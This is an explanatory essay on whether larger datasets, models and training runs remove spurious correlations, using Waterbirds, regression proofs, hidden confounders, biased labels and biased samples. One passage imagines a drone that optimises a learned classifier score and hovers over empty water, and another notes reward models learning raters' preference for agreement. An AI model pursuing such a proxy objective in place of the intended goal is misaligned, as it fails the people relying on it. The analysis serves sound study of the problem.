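# Does scaling data and training remove spurious correlations from what AI systems learn?

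## The claim and the terms it needs

A spurious correlation is a pattern that occurs with the right answer in a system's training data but doesn't determine that answer. For example, most photographs labelled "tench" in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, show an angler holding the fish. Similarly, networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to rely on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites both cases. In each, a network does well as long as the correlation holds. Many people expect such problems to shrink as developers train larger models on more data for longer.

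### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the standard test case, an artificial dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists the training counts, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the test counts.

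| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

A program that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" otherwise gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the same program gets exactly half right. Answering "landbird" every time would score 78% on the test set.

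A core feature, which some papers call a causal or invariant feature, is a property of the input that determines the right answer. A spurious feature is correlated with the right answer in training but does not determine it, so the correlation can break later. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) classifies beaks and wings in Waterbirds as core features and oceans and trees as spurious ones. The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are distinguishing examples, because in them the two features point to different answers. Only these 240 pictures separate a program that relies on the bird from one that relies on the background. The change from a 95/5 split in training to an even split in testing is a distribution shift, which means that the data a system is used on differs statistically from its training data.

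The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss on a fixed dataset as low as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the penalty for a bad answer. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the average. Getting them right still lowers the average, so training puts some pressure on the network to use more than the background. But a large network can get 56 pictures right by memorising them, and something like that seems to have happened. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified every training image correctly, including those in the small groups. On new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they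 penalised large weights so heavily that the network could no longer fit every training image, accuracy fell most on the small groups, with 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, usually one in which the spurious link runs the other way:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid (x,y) \in g\right]$$

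For the program that only looks for water it is zero, however good the average.

Most Waterbirds experiments start from a network already trained on ImageNet, so a Waterbirds score partly measures what the network learned before it saw any Waterbirds image. Using plain ERM, Joshi and colleagues got 65.7% on the worst group with the ImageNet training and 12.8% without it.

### Why the learned objective matters

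The learned objective is whatever a trained system in effect scores or pursues. It is a classifier's decision rule, a reward model's score, or an agent's goal. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons so that its score can guide the training of another model. A spurious correlation in the learned objective is a larger worry than a wrong label on one picture. In Waterbirds, the intended rule is about birds, but a rule that detects water also fits 95% of the training images.

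Suppose a camera drone carries the water-finding classifier and steers towards wherever the waterbird score is highest. It flies out over open water and stays there, whether or not a bird is present. The 5% error rate on the training photographs doesn't predict this behaviour, because the drone searches for high scores rather than sampling from those photographs, and water without a bird is easier to find than water with one. A program that only sorted old pictures by the same rule would make occasional mistakes, such as misclassifying a gull photographed in a forest.

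*Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), bases much of its argument on this step from predicting to acting. Developers train a model on static data and then let it act, and its actions produce situations that the data did not contain. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) had already found an example in systems that learn driving and other tasks by copying an expert. These systems could perform worse when they had access to more information.

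### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that scale removes spurious correlations has a weaker and a stronger version, which are easy to confuse. Spurious reliance is how much a model's output changes when only the spurious feature changes. $R_j(s)$ denotes the reliance on feature $j$ at scale $s$.

- Weak form: averaged over features, $R_j(s)$ falls as $s$ grows.
- Strong form: for every feature $j$ that matters, $R_j(s)$ falls to a level that does no harm in use.

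The weak form can be true when the strong form is false, because average reliance on spurious features falls if a model relies much less on ninety of them and slightly more on another ten. How much reliance is harmless also depends on the use, so an amount that is acceptable in a photo archive may be too much for the drone.

The two forms need different evidence. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, train a model to play video games by copying recorded human play, and their title amounts to the weak form for that setting. A single spurious feature that persists despite scaling is enough to refute the strong form. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models (models that take in pictures and text together) on 124 spurious patterns, and even the best of them relied on such patterns frequently. This result shows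 how much these models rely on spurious patterns but not whether scaling reduces that reliance, since smaller models might have done worse. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that scaling does not easily cure ERM's use of spurious features and that more diverse data may not be enough either when unobserved causes differ from place to place.

People who expect scale to help give three main reasons. First, a feature that matches the label by chance in a small sample will not keep matching it in a large one. Second, varied data contains exceptions, such as a duck in a car park, and each exception is evidence against predicting the label from the background. Third, shallow patterns compress data poorly, so a model that has to account for a lot of data should eventually replace them with the real causes.

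The comments under *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* contain a version of the compression argument. But a commenter who defends the post also expects more data and compute to mostly solve problems like Waterbirds, where the training set already has counterexamples. So the disagreement is mainly about what happens when a model is used on data that differ from its training data, especially when the difference comes from a cause the model cannot observe.

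### Five things called scale

The same post defines scaling as growth in static data, compute and model size together. Developers tend to increase these together, but each may affect a spurious feature differently. The term "scaling" is used for five different quantities.

- Number of examples. Ten times as many Waterbirds images from the same recipe would include about 560 waterbirds on land instead of 56, which is still 5% of the waterbirds.
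- Variety of examples. New backgrounds, or a different mix of the old ones, can change that 5%. Sheer number cannot.
- Model size, the number of adjustable parameters in the network.
- Training steps, the number of updates to those parameters. These can rise while the dataset stays fixed. After a single pass through the Waterbirds training set, the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% on its worst group; after 300 passes it got the 60.0% reported above.
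- Optimisation pressure on a reward, or how hard some process searches for outputs that a given score rates highly. Taking the best of four candidates is light pressure and taking the best of ten thousand is heavy, though the reward model is the same in both cases.

The association between scale and accuracy can depend on what is scaled and which accuracy is measured. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) evaluated 194 public vision-language models, partly on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. It reports rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars had a correlation of 0.41 with the number of training examples and 0.05 with model size, the latter statistically indistinguishable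 from zero. Model size had a correlation of 0.68 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

The 194 models differ in many ways at once, so none of these numbers isolates a cause. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group of UrbanCars, though they did better on UrbanCars about as often as they did worse. LaBonte and colleagues found that the effect of model size on Waterbirds depends on how training balances the two classes.

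### Measuring reliance

Ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal spurious reliance while the correlation still holds. Researchers have to break the correlation on purpose.

Researchers can remove the spurious feature from the test images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on their own versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background.

| Waterbirds and landbirds on their usual background in training | Worst group, backgrounds present | Worst group, grey background |
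|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the bottom row had trained on no distinguishing examples, yet it could still recognise the birds once the backgrounds were gone. (It too had been pretrained on ImageNet.) So a network can learn a feature without relying on it. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues made the same point with a different experiment in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They took a Waterbirds network and retrained only its last layer, which weighs the features that the earlier layers extract, on a small balanced set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%.

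Removing part of an image has a weakness, because the network still processes the blank area. In a related test with vertically stacked pairs of pictures, Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1. They caution that the network may still treat the blank space as a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Small differences between papers also deserve little weight, because results vary even between similar setups. Three papers, two of them from the same team, report worst-group accuracies of 60.0%, 68.8% and 73.8% for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM on Waterbirds or a close copy.

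A harsher test reverses the correlation, so that the spurious feature goes with the wrong answer. With two options, guessing gives 50%, so a score well below that means the spurious feature outweighs the core one. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post on learning from preferences, reports accuracy near 25% on a reversed test, whether training used 2,000 pairs of options or 128,000. Worst-group accuracy is a similar measure, since the worst group is usually one where the correlation is reversed. But it isolates the effect of the spurious feature less well, because a group can also score badly when its examples are hard. Even the network trained on balanced backgrounds scored below 92% on its worst group.

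The most direct method changes one feature and holds everything else still. If $c$ is the core feature and $s$ the spurious one, the quantity of interest is

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|f(c, s') - f(c, s)\right|\,\right]$$

which for Waterbirds means pasting the same bird onto a second background and recording how far the output $f$ moves. Text allows the same comparison. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports such differences for the Tülu 3 language models, which come with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and share their fine-tuning data. The measure was the score with a trigger in the prompt minus the score without it. One trigger was the phrase "Write a Python function", which led the models to leave out their usual line introducing the code. All three sizes had picked up the habits tested. The smallest showed them most consistently, but there was no obvious pattern with size.

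All of these methods require someone to name the feature before testing for it. That may be tolerable for the weak form, because a decent sample of known features gives some idea of the average. The strong form is harder to establish, since "every feature that matters" includes features that nobody has thought to test.

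## When more data removes a correlated feature

In linear regression, more data provably removes reliance on a spurious feature, however strongly that feature is correlated with the core one. A linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Training picks the weights that give the smallest average squared error. If the spurious feature changes by one unit while the other features stay fixed, the output changes by that feature's weight, so the size of the weight measures how much the model relies on the feature.

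### The proof

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, assume that the label depends on the core features plus random noise, and on nothing else. Stack the $n$ training inputs as the rows of a matrix $Z$, with a column for every feature, core and spurious alike. Put the labels in a vector $G$ and the noise in a vector $E$. The true weights $\theta^*$ have a zero in every spurious position, and

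$$G = Z\theta^* + E$$

Least squares without any penalty has an exact solution, and substituting the line above into it gives

$$\hat\theta = (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top G = \theta^* + (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top E$$

The term $\theta^*$ contains the true weights, including zero for the spurious feature, and the rest is estimation error. The noise has mean zero whatever the features are, so every entry of the error also has mean zero, and the expected spurious weight is exactly zero. This holds however strongly the core and spurious features are correlated, provided $Z^\top Z$ has an inverse. That requires at least as many examples as features and no feature that is an exact linear combination of the others.

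The regression gives no weight to a background that matches the label 95% of the time. Once it has accounted for the core feature, only noise remains in the label, and that noise is uncorrelated with whatever the background adds.

Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance slightly differently. They take an input, keep its spurious part, replace its core part with that of an unrelated input, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. A model that ignores the spurious part scores zero. They show in Proposition 4.1 that unpenalised regression also scores zero, up to a fluctuation of order $\log d/\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input.

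### What a strong correlation costs

A weight that is right on average can still be far off in a particular sample. Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, correlated at $r$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimated spurious weight in a large sample is

$$\text{Var}(\hat w_s) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-r^2)}$$

$1-r^2$ is the share of the spurious feature's variation that the core feature does not predict. Bombari and Mondelli use its many-feature counterpart, the Schur complement of the covariance matrix. If both features take only the values +1 and −1, equally often, $1-r^2$ determines the share of examples that distinguish them.

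| Correlation $r$ | Distinguishing examples per 10,000 | Variance compared with $r=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 times |
| 0.999 | 5 | 500 times |
| 1 | 0 | no unique estimate |

When two features are correlated at $r = 0.99$, a regression needs about 50 times as many examples to estimate their weights as precisely as it would if they were uncorrelated. At $r = 1$ no amount of data helps, because every pair of weights with the same sum fits equally well. Raising the share of distinguishing examples, those where the two features differ, from 0.5% to 5% improves precision about as much as collecting nine or ten times as many examples.

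By this measure, Waterbirds is an easy case. Its 95/5 split corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 if the classes are balanced, and 4,795 examples would be plenty for a regression given "bird type" and "background" as two clean numbers. The ERM network's low worst-group accuracy must have another cause, such as the need to work from pixels or the network's ability to memorise the exceptions.

### What a penalty does

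Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which makes estimates less erratic. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus $L$ times the sum of the squared weights. Because the weights are squared, splitting a weight of 1 evenly between two correlated features halves the penalty, from $1^2 = 1$ to $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. So the penalty moves some weight onto the spurious feature.

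Suppose the true weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. With unlimited data, the ridge solution satisfies

$$(1+L)\,w_c + r\,w_s = 1, \qquad r\,w_c + (1+L)\,w_s = r$$

and solving for the spurious weight gives

$$w_s = \frac{rL}{(1+L)^2 - r^2}$$

This formula doesn't include the number of examples, so if $L$ stays fixed, more samples bring the estimate closer to this value, not to zero. The table shows the case $r = 0.9$. Its last three columns give the average squared error that the penalty causes, as a fraction of the label's variance, excluding noise.

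| $L$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error, correlation holds | Error, correlation gone | Error, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.015 | 0.126 | 0.238 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.154 | 0.473 | 0.791 |

With $L = 0.1$, a developer who tests on data from the same source sees an error equal to 1.5% of the label's variance. The same model's error is sixteen times as large when the correlation reverses.

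Some software adds the penalty to the total loss over all examples instead of the average. The effective $L$ is then the chosen value divided by $n$, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. Ten times the data would then reduce the spurious weight from 0.225 to 0.043.

Theorem 1 of Bombari and Mondelli extends this to finite data with many features. When the number of examples and the number of features are both large, the reliance of a ridge regression settles near a predictable value, the one the unlimited-data formula would give with $L$ replaced by a larger effective penalty $\tau$. If $\mu_k$ are the variances of the data along its principal directions, $\tau$ solves

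$$L = \tau\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k + \tau}\right)$$

As $n$ grows, the sum matters less and $\tau$ falls towards $L$, but never below it. In a problem made of many independent copies of the two-feature pair, with $r = 0.9$ and $L = 0.01$, the equation gives a spurious weight of about 0.073 with two examples per feature, about 0.047 with ten, and 0.043 with unlimited data. Most of the reduction therefore comes early, and the weight that remains with unlimited data is due to the penalty.

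A moderate penalty often predicts better on ordinary test data than one close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this aim conflicts with reducing spurious reliance, because the penalty that minimises test loss on the training distribution lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature still rises with the penalty. In the two-feature formula, reliance rises until $L$ reaches $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and then falls, as a heavy penalty shrinks every weight. So a developer who tunes $L$ in the usual way, on held-out data from the same source, ends up with more spurious reliance than a slightly smaller penalty would have left.

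### Larger models and classifiers

An over-parameterised model can behave as if it were trained with a penalty on large weights, even when no penalty is added. Bombari and Mondelli show this for random-features models, which pass the input through a wide layer of fixed random units and fit only the final weights. When such a model has far more units than training examples, it relies on spurious features as much as a ridge regression on the original inputs does. The equivalent ridge penalty shrinks as the number of examples per input dimension rises. More data therefore still helps, but the penalty stays the same if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

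Experiments on Color-MNIST (handwritten digits tinted so that colour is correlated with the digit) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), including some with two-layer networks, supported the theory. These models are small by current standards, and the random-features result concerns a network whose first layer is not trained, so it suggests how large trained networks might behave but doesn't prove it.

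Unlike in regression, the advantage of small weights in classification can remain even as the penalty goes to zero. When some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that put every training example at least a fixed distance on the right side of the boundary. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this favours features with large variance, since a small weight on such a feature already moves the output a lot.

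Their simulation used 1,000 examples and a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was scaled five times as large as the core feature. As they added features of pure noise, ordinarily trained models used the spurious feature to classify the 90% and the noise features to memorise the rest. Whitening, which transforms the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than examples, and still helped a great deal beyond that point. A vanishing penalty is therefore enough for the regression theorem but not for a classifier that can memorise the exceptions.

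### Correlations that arise by chance

The correlations discussed so far exist in the source of the data. A feature can also correlate with the labels by chance, and this kind of correlation shrinks as the sample grows. With $n$ examples, an unrelated feature typically has a sample correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the label, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.001 for a million.

But a dataset with many features offers many chances for a lucky match. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive the distribution of the largest chance correlation among $p$ candidates. For a single feature chosen from $p$ independent ones, their result implies a typical size of about

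$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}}$$

One example from Fan and colleagues uses gene measurements from 90 people, with 47,292 candidate predictors of one gene's activity. A typical unrelated predictor would have a correlation of about 0.1 with the target, but the highest correlation among such predictors would reach nearly 0.5 by chance. A standard selection method picked 25 predictors, and the resulting fit had a correlation of 0.92 with the data. Fan and colleagues leave open whether even this fit is better than unrelated variables could produce.

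The largest chance correlation depends on the number of features only through a logarithm, so adding examples usually shrinks it even when the number of features grows too. Going from 100 examples and a thousand features to 10,000 examples and a million features cuts it from about 0.37 to 0.05. Chance correlations with combinations of features are harder to remove, because the number of combinations grows so fast. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes a simulation with 60 observations and 6,400 unrelated variables, in which the best combination of just four was practically indistinguishable from the target. A large neural network can form far more combinations than that, which is one way to describe how it memorises. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, prove for two simplified kinds of network that this memorisation weakens as the model generalises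 better.

*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* also separates chance correlations from real but unintended ones, and uses shuffling to tell them apart. The paper fits a model for one gene to data from 148 prostate-cancer samples and measures how the other genes correlate with what the model leaves unexplained. It then shuffles the samples so that only chance correlations can remain. The original data had more large correlations than the shuffled data. More samples would have removed the chance correlations but left the real ones.

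### Does more data bring more spurious correlations?

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, conclude nearly the opposite, that larger datasets contain more meaningless correlations. They rely on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics about patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. For example, every string of nine binary digits contains three equal digits that are evenly spaced. Larger datasets must contain longer patterns, even when the data come from coin tosses. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data, and they add a counting argument that nearly all long strings are random in the sense that no program can compress them much.

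The theorems are correct, but they concern a different kind of pattern from the one a trained model exploits. They guarantee a regularity somewhere in the data, but that regularity may cover a vanishingly small share of the data. Calude and Longo cite a conjectured bound under which a trillion binary digits would be sure to contain six equal digits at equal spacing. A model trained on average loss gains essentially nothing from six digits in a trillion. A correlation across the whole dataset would affect the model, but chance correlations of this kind shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. The counting argument has a similar gap, since it counts all possible strings equally, and photographs and text are far from typical strings.

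Calude and Longo's warning does apply to someone who searches a growing database for any pattern and acts on whatever turns up. That person keeps adding candidate patterns, and the number of candidates can grow faster than the sample size. Calude and Longo were criticizing this practice in reply to the slogan that enough data makes theory unnecessary.

The argument of Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, is closer to machine learning. They start from the premise that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label, because context can always reverse it ("amazing" can appear in a scathing review). People who build datasets introduce such links anyway. Gardner and colleagues model this by supposing that a person who comes across "amazing" with a negative label discards the example with probability $q$ and draws another. In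 the resulting data,

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{"amazing"}) = \frac{1}{2-q}$$

which is 0.5 without bias and 0.526 for $q = 0.1$. They conclude that realistic datasets deviate more and more from the ideal as they grow.

Sample size does not appear in this formula either, but it does affect detection. A statistical test flags a word when its observed share exceeds $1/2 + z/(2\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs and $z$ sets the strictness of the test. This threshold falls as $n$ rises. Gardner and colleagues correct for testing 28,000 words in one dataset, and with that correction a word with $q = 0.1$ would need about 9,000 occurrences to be flagged. So more artifacts become detectable as a dataset grows, but each is only as strong as before. Gardner and colleagues also found far fewer artifacts in a 24% sample of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled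 for whether one follows from the other. The change in the threshold would be enough to produce that result.

Gardner and colleagues fed trained models single words and compared the predictions for words strongly tied to a label with those for words that were not. The gap in predicted probability was 8 to 15 percentage points for a model trained on SNLI and 2 points for one trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size. They attribute the difference to dataset size, but the two models differed in architecture as well as data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It is still plausible that a small dataset can be too noisy for a model to pick up a weak correlation that a larger one makes clear.

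A model can also stop relying on a correlation that remains in the data, as the regression proof shows. Suppose 99% of readers would call a particular sentence containing "amazing" positive. Discarding a tenth of the negative examples raises that figure to 99.1%. If readers split evenly on the sentence, the same change raises it from 50% to 52.6%. A model that can use the whole sentence therefore gains from the word mainly when the rest is ambiguous, and a one-word input is about as ambiguous as text can be. Gardner and colleagues themselves warn that such inputs may not reflect how models treat words in context.

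Not every word that predicts a label poses a danger, so a count of correlated words overstates how many could cause harm. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with the example of restaurant reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" go with praise. Swapping "pizza" for another dish leaves the sentiment unchanged, and other reviewers could easily dislike pizza. Swapping "amazing" for "greasy" changes the sentiment. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, words are uninformative only when probabilities balance exactly, so correlations appear even without biased annotators. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise points out that labels do depend on some of the features that researchers call spurious.

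### The conditions for the good case

The regression result depends on several conditions, and if any one of them fails, reliance can survive a very large dataset.

- The model observes the core feature. If an unobserved cause drives the label, or the core feature reaches the model through noise, the best-fitting spurious weight is generally no longer zero.
- The labels are free of the spurious feature once the core feature is known. Annotators who glance at the background whenever a bird is blurred break this condition, and more labels from them repeat the habit. Gardner and colleagues expect additional annotators to cancel out personal quirks but not shared ones, such as wording that everyone copied from the same instructions.
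- Distinguishing examples are present in sufficient number. People can write them on purpose, with mixed results. When annotators edited yes/no questions in a way that changed the answer a little under half the time, Gardner and colleagues found that nearly all the single-word correlations disappeared. A set of edited film reviews, in which every edit flipped the label, showed no visible improvement.
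- The model is adequate, meaning that it can express the true rule. Demand for electricity is high in both very cold and very hot weather. A model limited to a straight line in temperature will miss this and put weight on anything correlated with extreme weather, such as school closures, however many days of data it has.
- Training runs to convergence with little penalty. In the two-feature example with $r = 0.9$, gradient descent from zero with a step size of 0.1 gives a spurious weight of 0.39 after 10 steps, 0.18 after 100 and practically zero after 1,000, even with unlimited data. For classifiers, the examples must also be too numerous for the model to memorise the exceptions.

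## When unlimited data leaves the correlation in place

The regression proof assumed that the model's input captures the core feature clearly and that the label depends on nothing else. If either assumption fails, more data only brings the model closer to a predictor that uses the spurious feature.

### A hidden common cause

The Alignment Forum post on causal confusion makes its case with shorts and ice cream. A person wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun is out, and a model sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. On days with shorts, the chance of ice cream is 90% in sunshine and 25% otherwise. If a share $q$ of those days is sunny, the best prediction from shorts alone is

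$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.9\,q + 0.25\,(1-q)$$

Training data from places where $q = 0.8$ give 0.72 + 0.05 = 77%. In a place where $q = 0.2$, the correct figure is 0.18 + 0.20 = 38%, so the model's prediction is 39 percentage points too high. More records from the sunny places only make the 77% estimate more precise.

Collecting data from the duller place doesn't fix this. If half the records with shorts come from each kind of place, the model predicts 57.5% everywhere, which is 19.5 points too low in one and too high by the same amount in the other. It has to make the same prediction in both places because a record of someone in shorts looks the same in each. With a column for the place, the model could learn 77% and 38% separately, but that wouldn't help in a town missing from the data. With a column for the weather, it could learn 90% and 25%, which hold in every town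 in the example.

The post takes $q$ to be the share of all days that are sunny. This is slightly off, because people wear shorts mostly in the sun. Suppose they wear shorts on 60% of sunny days and 10% of dull ones, and that ice cream depends only on the sun. Where 80% of days are sunny, the chance of ice cream is 87% on days with shorts and 67% on days without. Where 20% of days are sunny, the chance on days with shorts is 64%. Accounting for when people wear shorts therefore shrinks the gap between the two places from 39 points to 23, but doesn't close it.

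Shorts have no effect on ice cream here, so handing them out in the sunny place leaves the chance of ice cream at 77%, the average over all its days. A model that treats the gap between 87% and 67% as the effect of shorts would expect a gain of about 20 points. By handing out shorts, the model creates days when people wear them for reasons other than the weather.

### A core feature seen through noise

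A cause that the model cannot see at all is the extreme case of a cause that it sees badly. Let the core feature, with variance 1, equal the label exactly, but let the model receive it with independent noise of variance $v$ added. The spurious feature also has variance 1, arrives without noise, and has a correlation of $r$ with the true core feature. With unlimited data and no penalty, the regression weights satisfy

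$$(1+v)\,w_c + r\,w_s = 1, \qquad r\,w_c + w_s = r$$

and the solution is

$$w_c = \frac{1-r^2}{1+v-r^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{rv}{1+v-r^2}$$

The noise acts like a ridge penalty on the core weight alone. Here are the weights for $r = 0.9$, with the average squared error as a fraction of the label's variance.

| Noise $v$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error, correlation holds | Error, correlation gone | Error, correlation reversed |
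|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 1.30 | 2.45 |
| Core feature hidden | 0 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.81 | 3.43 |

At $v = 0.5$, the model gives the spurious feature more than twice the weight of the core feature, even though the spurious feature has no influence on the label. Once the correlation breaks, the model does about as badly as one that always predicts the average. A model that ignored the spurious feature would have an error of 0.33 whether or not the correlation held. Training favors the model that uses the spurious feature because the correlation holds in the training data, where that model's error is only 0.14.

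Measuring the core feature more accurately reduces the spurious weight even when adding more examples does not. Averaging ten independent readings of the core feature cuts $v$ from 0.5 to 0.05 and the spurious weight from 0.65 to 0.19. In Waterbirds, sharper photographs would reduce the reliance on backgrounds, but ten times as many blurred ones would not. Label noise, unlike noise in the core feature, averages out as the dataset grows.

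Statisticians know this problem from studies that try to "control for" a badly measured cause. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* simulates ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise with the heat, and controls for subjective ratings of how hot it was. A spurious link between sales and deaths remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples make such a link easier to detect, as *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out for research on diet. That paper also rejects a suggestion that the bias can shrink again as the measurement of the common cause gets worse. This is consistent with the formula above, in which $w_s$ keeps rising with $v$.

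The same thing happens to systems that learn by copying an expert. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) study a learner that sees part of the expert's situation only through noisy measurements. Standard imitation can then settle on a systematically biased policy when conditions change, whether the learner uses the noisy measurements or ignores them.

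### Labels that reward the spurious feature

Sometimes the label itself depends on the spurious feature, because the people or instruments that produce it respond to that feature. Suppose annotators give each item a score of

$$y = c + b\,s + \text{noise}$$

when only $c$ ought to count. This label depends on $s$, so the spurious weight in an unpenalised regression converges to $b$. With $b = 0.1$, $r = 0.9$ and noise of variance 1, the standard error of that weight is 0.07 for 1,000 labels and 0.007 for 100,000. The smaller dataset can hardly distinguish the annotators' habit from zero, while the larger one teaches it accurately. Held-out labels from the same annotators contain the same habit, so the test score improves as the model picks it up.

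A classifier that outputs only the more likely label can tolerate some labelling bias. If annotators call 30% of blurred landbirds on water "waterbird", "landbird" is still the more likely label, and more data makes the classifier choose it more reliably. If they mislabel 60% of them, the classifier learns the mistake. A system that outputs a score picks up even a slight bias, which matters for reward models when raters favour answers that agree with them. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, using a simplified model of learning from preference data, that more data from the same distribution doesn't reduce reliance on spurious correlations.

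### Biased samples

Accurate labels can still mislead if the wrong examples reach the dataset. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the effect on a sample average:

$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's value and whether they are in the sample. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ extremely close to zero, but other ways of collecting data don't.

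Meng applies the formula to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, where $\rho$ for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. If the electorate is evenly split and the sample is 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people would be about as accurate. The conventional margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a point, so the survey would look precise but miss the true value by about 76 standard errors.

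In the formula, the error falls as $f$ grows only if $\rho$ stays the same. If 0.95% of one candidate's supporters respond and 1.05% of the other's do, the error is 2.5 points. If ten times the effort, with the same difference in willingness, raises those rates to 9.5% and 10.5%, the error is still 2.5 points, because $\rho$ has risen to 0.017. A developer who gathers ten times as many web pages by the same rules faces much the same problem.

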